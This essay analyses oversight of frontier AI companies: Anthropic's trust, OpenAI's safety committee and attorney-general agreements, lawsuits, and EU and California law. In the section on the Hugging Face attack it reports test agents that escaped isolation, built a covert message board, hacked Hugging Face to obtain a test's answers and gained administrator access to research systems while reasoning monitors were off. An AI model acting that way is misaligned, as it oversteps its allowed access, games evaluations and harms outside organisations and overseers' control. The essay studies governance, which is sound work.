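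Readers of his post challenged the word "powerless". One argued that a body with limited powers still has powers, much as an American president has a veto that Congress can override. This reader would call the trust powerless only if investors could easily block it, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Anthropic's promise of a rising supermajority supports this view. Another reader suggested an innocent reason for the secrecy, which was that the trust's powers might be strong and Anthropic might not want customers or future investors to expect a repeat of the OpenAI crisis. That explanation works less well for the largest investors, who had probably seen the terms already.

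Readers in the same exchange also debated whether OpenAI's board had been powerless in 2023. In the days after the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets often gave him less than an even chance of returning as chief executive. The reader who objected to "powerless" took this as a sign that a slightly different dismissal might have succeeded. Another replied that the odds reflected only what traders knew, and that the board might have been bound to fail because of facts few outsiders knew, such as the strength of Microsoft's position.

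To illustrate the disagreement, suppose guardians can try to halt a product, which would prevent 100 units of harm, or ask for a delay, which would prevent 40. Investors would tolerate the delay but not the halt. If investors can remove the guardians, sensible guardians ask for the delay and prevent 40 units. If investors cannot remove them, the guardians may attempt the halt, but staff or owners may still defeat it by other means, in which case no harm is prevented. If the halt has probability h of surviving, attempting it prevents 100h units on average, which is better than the delay only if h is above 0.4.

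Guardians who judge h correctly never do worse without the failsafe, because they can still choose the delay, and they do better if h is high. At h = 0.8, attempting the halt prevents 80 units of harm on average, while the delay prevents 40. The failsafe helps their mission only if they would otherwise overestimate their power. If they believe h is 0.8 when it is really 0.2, they attempt the halt and prevent only 20 units on average. Fried and Reiter's argument therefore depends on guardians being likely to overreach, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI arguably did. Stein-Perlman worries that investors might not tolerate even the delay, in which case the trustees would prevent no harm.

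Two failures are weak evidence that overreach is typical. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, including Anthropic. They add that Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI director and scientist who had voted to dismiss Altman, did not give their own new companies such guardians. Both may have wanted to keep control. The count also depends on how such guardians are defined. A self-governing foundation has long held most of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which has prospered. But that foundation also owns a large minority of the shares, so it loses money whenever it sacrifices the company's profit.

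The failsafe has a more basic drawback when the danger falls mainly on outsiders, because investors would bear the whole cost of halting a profitable model but only part of the damage from a disaster. Anthropic created the trust because ordinary stockholders have this bias, and then let a large enough group of them overrule it. Fried and Reiter can answer that investors and staff overruled the board at OpenAI without any clause allowing it, and that a formal vote is at least more orderly than a mass resignation. If founders and employees now hold the failsafe, they may give more weight to the public's interest than a pension fund would, but they also have more of their reputation and careers tied to the product.

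### Events that would test each view

The clearest test of Stein-Perlman's fear would be an open disagreement between the trust's directors and Anthropic's management over a model worth a great deal of money. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion with all potential shares included, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A delay that cut its value by 5% would cost stockholders about $75 billion. Suppose the directors insisted on such a delay over the founders' objections. If the delay held and the trustees kept their powers, the fear would look exaggerated. Stein-Perlman would have been right if the founders and employees stripped the trust of its powers, or if the trustees gave way completely when threatened.

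Fried and Reiter predict something between those outcomes, in which the trustees accept a shorter delay or stricter safeguards and the company carries on without a crisis. An observer might struggle to distinguish this from surrender, because the trustees ask for less in both cases. It would differ from surrender if the smaller measure required the company to give something up and removed part of the danger.

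The criticism of guardians whom investors cannot remove would be weaker if such guardians stopped a valuable product on safety grounds and the decision stood for years without the company being ruined or the guardians losing their influence. The OpenAI Foundation may eventually provide such a case. Another reversal like the one at OpenAI in November 2023 would strengthen the criticism.

Anthropic could answer part of Stein-Perlman's question without a crisis by publishing the trust agreement, or just the required percentages and the classes of stock that count towards them. A threshold that the founders could reach with a few allies would support his view, while one that required broad agreement among independent holders would not. He also asked Anthropic to promise to announce any change to the trust's powers, so that nobody could quietly weaken them before a disagreement.

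A slowdown that Anthropic's managers choose themselves would reveal little about the trust. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development without the rest of the industry. The two positions could conflict if a competitor were about to overtake the company. The trust's directors would then have to decide whether to hold the chief executive to his promise, and the trustees would have to decide whether to keep directors who chose not to.

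## OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Since October 2025 its powers have rested partly on promises OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An elected official can therefore step in, at least in principle, if the company ignores the committee or the committee neglects its work.

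The attorneys general had this influence because they supervise charities. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit and holds charitable assets in California. In late 2024 it proposed to turn its business into a separate public benefit corporation and limit the nonprofit to philanthropy. Both attorneys general pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI changed the plan, and they agreed not to object to the new version if OpenAI met a list of conditions.

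### The terms that bear on halting

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) contains California's conditions. It is an agreement between Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit, and the company is not a party to it. The nonprofit promises that the company's charter and contracts will contain certain terms, so several of the most important provisions depend on those documents.

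Clause 8 allows OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider stockholders' returns on these issues, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh returns against the public interest. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring. The clause does not bind the engineers and managers who decide from day to day whether a test may continue.

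The committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". Clause 9 requires the company to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions in that area. The right must be consistent with practice before the restructuring. A September 2024 board resolution and the contract would show what that means, but OpenAI has published neither. California should at least have a copy of the contract, because the clause requires OpenAI to supply it promptly, along with any material amendments.

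Under clause 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they are given. These rights help only with information that reaches the directors, so the chair is no more likely than they are to see a warning that employees do not pass up to the board.

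Clause 11 lets the committee require "mitigation measures", including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the clause doesn't specify how far in advance.

Clause 13 requires the company to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the employees, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company therefore has no right to withhold these resources from its reviewer, but the nonprofit has to ask for them.

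Clause 19 also requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. This gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the decision. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review these transactions, but the memorandum does not require the nonprofit to pay for experts to judge whether a model is dangerous. Clause 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

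Delaware obtained similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the mission-only duty, the power to halt releases, the chair's access and advance notice of significant changes in governance. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Two attorneys general, who answer to different voters, could therefore enforce the committee's powers.

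### From the committee to a court

If the company resisted the committee, a halt would depend on these steps:

1. The committee withholds its approval or requires a halt.
2. The company's managers and directors obey, or go ahead anyway.
3. If they go ahead, the nonprofit's board can sue over the contract or replace the company's directors.
4. If the nonprofit's board does nothing, an attorney general can sue its directors for neglecting their duties, and California can also sue under the memorandum.
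5. A judge decides whether to order the company to comply.

As with other contractual approval rights, if the company goes ahead without the committee's consent, its decision stands by default. The release remains in place until the nonprofit's board or an attorney general acts, and probably until a judge does too.

The nonprofit's board looks like the weakest part of this chain of oversight. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every nonprofit director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. If those directors let a release go ahead over the committee's objection, they would then have to decide, as directors of the nonprofit, whether to sue the company or remove themselves. Either step would mean admitting a mistake.

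Clause 14 gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit's board. One or two such directors can insist on a discussion but cannot outvote the others. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. This may remind them that those duties conflict, but they still have to serve both boards.

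Investors can also pressure the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that only the nonprofit can appoint these directors, but stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit held 26% of the company after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, removing a director would take about 90% of the other stockholders' votes (66.7 ÷ 74). Investors could punish a cautious director this way, but the nonprofit could appoint a replacement with the same views.

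An attorney general can act only on what the office learns. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not provide for such meetings with the safety committee. It also does not require anyone to tell the attorney general that the company has refused a demand to halt, though Kolter could still call the office himself.

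California's attorney general also has reasons to hesitate before stopping a large local company. The memorandum states that OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. These economic benefits raise C, the cost of halting, in the model of the executor's choice.

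### What the committee has done

Kolter had declined to tell the press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, but in May 2026 he had to answer as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

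The testimony is good evidence that the committee's power has some practical effect. It also shows an advantage that an approval right has over a purely advisory role. The company needs the committee's final review before it can launch, so the committee can slow a release just by asking questions.

Two requests are too few to show how the company would respond to an unwelcome one. If it resisted a third of all requests, it would still accept two in a row 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). Little is publicly known about when or why the committee made its requests. Delaying a minor launch by a week would harm the company far less than abandoning a flagship model, and a careful committee might ask only for delays it expected to get. Clause 11 allows the committee to require delays, but Kolter described it as requesting them, perhaps because a request was enough.

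The committee's capacity is more doubtful than its legal authority. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. The committee could be borrowing company employees under clause 13 without outsiders knowing, but those employees would report to managers whose work the committee reviews.

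The nonprofit also has a financial reason to want fast growth. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which takes effect if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that the warrant could influence the committee's release decisions. The mission-only duty forbids the committee from considering such a gain, but it is hard to check whether a director did so.

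### The Hugging Face attack

The attack of July 2026 tested the structure outside a product launch, the situation its designers had probably thought more about. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of experimental models on its own systems at the time. Not For Private Gain compiled most of the chronology below from OpenAI's reports, researchers' talks and press coverage.

| Date | What happened |
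|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents start to exchange messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI patches it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| Weekend of 11 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face |
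| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board in May but did not understand its significance. OpenAI accidentally erased the board when it rebuilt a crashed service, and the agents found another way to communicate three days later. The agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Others gained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems.

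Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications its customers use. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. It learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident.

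OpenAI has said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. The company has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, whether the committee had reviewed the testing arrangements, or whether it demanded anything afterwards. If employees did not pass on the warnings, the failure was in detection, and no power to halt would have helped. If the committee knew in June and did nothing, it shares the blame.

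The chair's right to information would not have helped much if the company's directors were uninformed too. Responders made the 27 June decision during an operation, when they had to judge quickly whether strange activity was serious. A committee of part-time directors could not have made that judgement for them, but it could have required in advance that monitors be running before such tests began, or that responders report any escape to it within a day. It is not publicly known whether the committee had tried to impose either requirement.

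### Whether the power covers training

The memorandum supports two readings of the committee's power over training and internal testing. Clause 9 covers "model development" as well as deployment, and training is plainly part of development. The committee's approval right extends to the company's safety and security actions in both areas. On one reading, those actions include evaluations that give experimental models hacking tasks, so the company needs the committee's approval to run them.

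A lawyer for the company could answer that the only halt clause 11 mentions is halting a release. The words "up to and including" may mark the most drastic measure the committee can require, which would leave it with milder measures during training. Clause 9 also ties the approval right to past practice. If the committee reviewed little besides finished models shortly before launch in the period before the restructuring, the right might cover little more now.

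The broader reading fits the wording of clause 9 better, since a right to approve only releases would make the word "development" almost redundant. But it is harder to apply. A release is a single event that the company has to plan, so managers know when to seek approval. Training involves thousands of smaller decisions, and an approval right means little until somebody specifies which of them need the committee's consent. The unpublished contract may specify them.

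OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how staff should judge and handle dangerous capabilities, but an employee who followed it in June would not have learned when to involve the safety committee. The framework applies to models that the company uses internally, and it calls for OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of risk until suitable safeguards exist. The version current in September 2026 dated from April 2025, before the restructuring. It did not mention the committee's power to require a halt or that OpenAI now consisted of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework. Critics have separately accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law with an earlier release.

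### Pauses that management chose

OpenAI stopped or slowed several projects after the attack. In August it paused some training and testing of its model Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 25 September it announced a pause in training its most capable models. California alleges that this pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint. Around the same time OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

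Public accounts attribute these decisions to the company. None is known to be an act of the committee, though it may have influenced them in private. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop training at short notice when its managers want to, but not what would happen if the committee wanted to stop and the managers did not.

Whether managers or the committee ordered a pause matters most when it ends, because managers who choose to pause can also choose when to resume. OpenAI restarted the August run before it had updated its framework for models with critical capabilities. If the committee had required the pause, OpenAI would have needed the committee's agreement to restart. The company may have obtained that agreement anyway, but it has not said so.

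### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack and less than seven weeks after he served his subpoena. The state is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. According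 to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted in reports to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks, and some may have been minor, but a regulator that relied on public disclosures would have known of only about a third of them. Bonta obtained the larger number while complaining that OpenAI was withholding most of what he had asked for.

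The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could instead count each misleading statement or each misled customer, which might bring the total far higher. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably be the most important remedy. It could also cover training directly, where the committee's own power is uncertain.

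OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The point about the industry has some support. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). That would not excuse OpenAI if its own statements misled the public, but it does suggest that an order against one company would leave much of the danger in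 place.

Neither of California's claims depends on the memorandum. The complaint's introduction does not mention the memorandum, the safety committee or the mission-only duty, and the state could bring the same two claims against a company that had never been a charity. The state may still use OpenAI's promises in the memorandum as evidence. But Bonta did not present the case as a response to the company refusing a committee demand, so no one has yet tried to enforce such a demand in court.

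Bonta had practical reasons to choose the Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance. Both apply to the company itself and let a judge act on what it did. The memorandum directly binds only the nonprofit, sets no penalties and relies on vague terms in unpublished contracts. To win under it, the state might have to prove what the committee knew and why the directors acted as they did. OpenAI's commitments to the attorney general may have helped in other ways, such as through the regular meetings, but Bonta evidently still thought he needed a subpoena.

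Some groups had wanted him to use the memorandum earlier. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The memorandum leaves him some room to do so, because he agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. But unwinding a restructuring after investors have relied on it would be much harder than preventing it, and both parties must consent in writing to end the memorandum.

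Other states are potential enforcers too. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint letter from attorneys general who believe the company may have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws. They have no agreement with OpenAI like California's, but their states depend less on the company's success than California does.

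The suit is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. In the meantime, the company can keep training and testing models unless a judge grants an interim order. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

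## AI laws and agreements in which one body warns and another acts

The European Union and California have passed laws specifically for AI developers, and both laws separate the people who may notice a danger from the official who can act on it. California's November suit against OpenAI relies on laws much older than the AI industry. Other American officials have also gone to court under general laws, or have asked AI companies for restraint without the power to require it.

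| Arrangement | Who warns or asks | Who can act | If that actor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A panel of 60 experts | European Commission | The model stays on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and outside complainants | State attorney general | The company pays no penalty |
| Florida's motion against OpenAI | State attorney general | A state judge | Development continues |
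| New York City Council's subpoena | The council | A judge | The witness can stay away |
| Government institutes and outside evaluators | The evaluators | The AI company | The release goes ahead |
| Request to stagger GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | OpenAI | The release goes ahead as planned |

### The European Union's expert panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises their developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Under Article 93, those steps include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it from the market and recalling it.

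A fine can reach 3% of a developer's yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with yearly sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If a recall would cost it €4 billion, it would save money by refusing, unless it also faced further fines or the loss of its European customers.

The panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU as a whole, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter duties. The law presumes a model is that powerful if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

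The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, 31 of 60, to support an alert. Members who do not vote therefore count against it. If 20 fail to respond, 31 of the remaining 40 must agree, which is more than three-quarters. The panel's rules must also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object, but the regulation leaves open whether the panel may use it for alerts.

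The Commission has to decide what to do about an alert but does not have to act on it. The European Commission's *Article 90*, which gives the law's text, says the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one. An explanatory passage in the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces, uses stronger wording, describing alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Such passages help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own, so the weaker wording prevails.

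Under the implementing regulation, the AI Office must either launch a measure or close the alert within two weeks after the alert is complete. The office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, so the deadline can slip. It must give reasons when it turns down the panel's request to obtain documents from a developer, but not when it closes an alert. The regulation also requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but does not make clear whether this includes alerts.

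New York's police department left hundreds of disciplinary cases unread. The deadline should stop officials from doing the same with an alert, but they can still read it and close it without telling anyone why.

The panel depends on the Commission in other ways too. The Commission appoints its members for two years and can dismiss those who no longer meet its rules on independence. The AI Office helps run the secretariat. The member in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel, and then the AI Office's agreement, to see a developer's internal documents. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, so they have little reason to please the companies.

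In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its own powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it appointed the experts only on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

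The panel is not publicly known to have issued an alert, but it has advised the AI Office. After a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October 2026, it contributed questions to the office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An alert would add little while the Commission is already asking the panel's questions. It would matter more if the Commission lost interest, but officials could then close the alert.

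### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

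Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the summer's incidents. She said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In July, officials had told Reuters that both companies informed them of incidents before going public (Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). Both accounts can be true if the companies disclosed the best-known incidents early and others late or not at all.

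To improve its chances of finding problems, the Commission added 38 people to the AI Office before enforcement began and opened a confidential channel for industry employees to report violations. These measures also matter for the panel, since its part-time experts are unlikely to be the first to hear about an accident inside a company's test system.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had publicly used only its mildest power.

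Part of the delay may come from doubt about the law. The AI Act exempts some research, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during research. If a court disagreed, the panel might be able to warn about a model still being tested while the Commission could do little about it.

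Political pressure can make enforcement harder. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Before enforcement of the AI Act began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's president to urge her to use the new powers firmly, arguing that the Act's credibility depended on penalties. In the model of the executor's choice, Trump's threat raises C, the cost of halting, while the letter was meant to make inaction less attractive. But criticism from researchers is much easier to bear than a trade dispute, which would hurt member states immediately.

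### Complaints under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it bans misleading statements about whether they do. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can seek penalties. An outsider who thinks a company has broken its own framework can complain, but lacks the right to sue that complainants to the Federal Election Commission have.

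The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent complaint in February 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and classed it as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model against dangers like deception and sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

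*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

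The September complaint is simpler to check. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and counted these releases as three violations. OpenAI said that it was confident it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

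A court can impose up to $1 million per violation. If it counted each release as one violation, the total would be at most $3 million, which would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. A finding that OpenAI had broken its safety promises might hurt the company more, because customers and other regulators could use the finding.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the law's requirement as choosing your own rules and then following them. If a company commits to a specific test on a specific date, a breach is easy to catch, but a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can defend almost anything. Judges who expect defiance sometimes write vague rulings to hide it, and under this law the company under review writes the vague text itself. Even a clear breach would lead to a fine, which the company could pay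 without withdrawing the model.

Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack relied on other laws, so it did not address either complaint. His office may be investigating the complaints in private, but it will not comment, so neither the Midas Project nor voters can tell a slow investigation from a decision to do nothing.

### Courts in Florida and New York

In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed ChatGPT's dangers. Prosecutors had already reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a judge in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and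 place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Uthmeier also wanted OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop describing it as safe or accurate.

If the judge granted the request in that form, an independent body would gain the power to approve or block OpenAI's new models. Until then, OpenAI can keep developing them, because the motion alone does not require it to stop. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* noted that the decision lay with the judge.

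The motion relied on OpenAI's own statements. Sam Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and Uthmeier wrote that the company had asked government "to tie them to the mast". Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reported that Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with states on rules for the whole industry. A company can consistently support industry-wide rules while opposing a rule that binds only itself, because that rule would let its competitors overtake it.

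A judge would have other reasons for caution. Like the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, Uthmeier might fail to show irreparable harm, since he would have to connect future models to harm in Florida. Most of the lawsuit concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, which has little to do with the danger of training a new model. A county-level court may also hesitate to control research in other states, which is much further from its usual work than the requests about children in Florida.

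The New York City Council sought only testimony from SpaceX, and the company agreed to give it without a judge's involvement. On 28 September the council subpoenaed Elon Musk and the AI unit of his company SpaceX to appear at a hearing on AI safety a week later. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath on 5 October, but nobody came from SpaceX. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, called this a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the council would go to court. On 13 October CNBC reported that SpaceX had agreed to testify three days later, according to *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of CNBC's coverage.

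Menin attributed the change to the threat of enforcement. SpaceX did not comment, so this is the council's account, but the timing supports it. So does the behaviour of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which Menin said had agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas.

The threat worked because a judge would probably have enforced the subpoena and because a company loses little by sending an executive to answer questions for a few hours. In the model's terms, C, the loss from obeying, was small enough that even a modest A, the loss from refusing, could exceed it. The episode is therefore good evidence that a credible threat of court action can produce information, but it gives little reason to think such a threat could stop a model worth billions of dollars. A company that expects to lose that much has strong reason to let the judge decide and then appeal.

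### Requests without legal force

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models for their governments, often before release and with the developer's agreement. They can warn the developer or their own government, but they cannot forbid a release. A developer that disliked their findings could also refuse to let them test its next model, so each institute has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

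In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Here, too, the company decides what to do about a warning. The evaluators can apply pressure mainly by publishing, and the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research show how much this depends on what the company lets them disclose. European law gives outside evaluation a firmer basis. Virkkunen told ECO that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The Commission can therefore question a company that stops inviting evaluators, although the evaluators still cannot stop a release.

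Leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month. Ignoring it would not in itself break the law, but voluntary promises can acquire legal force later. SB 53 made companies' once-voluntary safety frameworks binding, and a company that falsely tells customers it follows an accord may violate consumer protection law. The effect of such a promise then depends on whether a prosecutor or regulator is willing to act.

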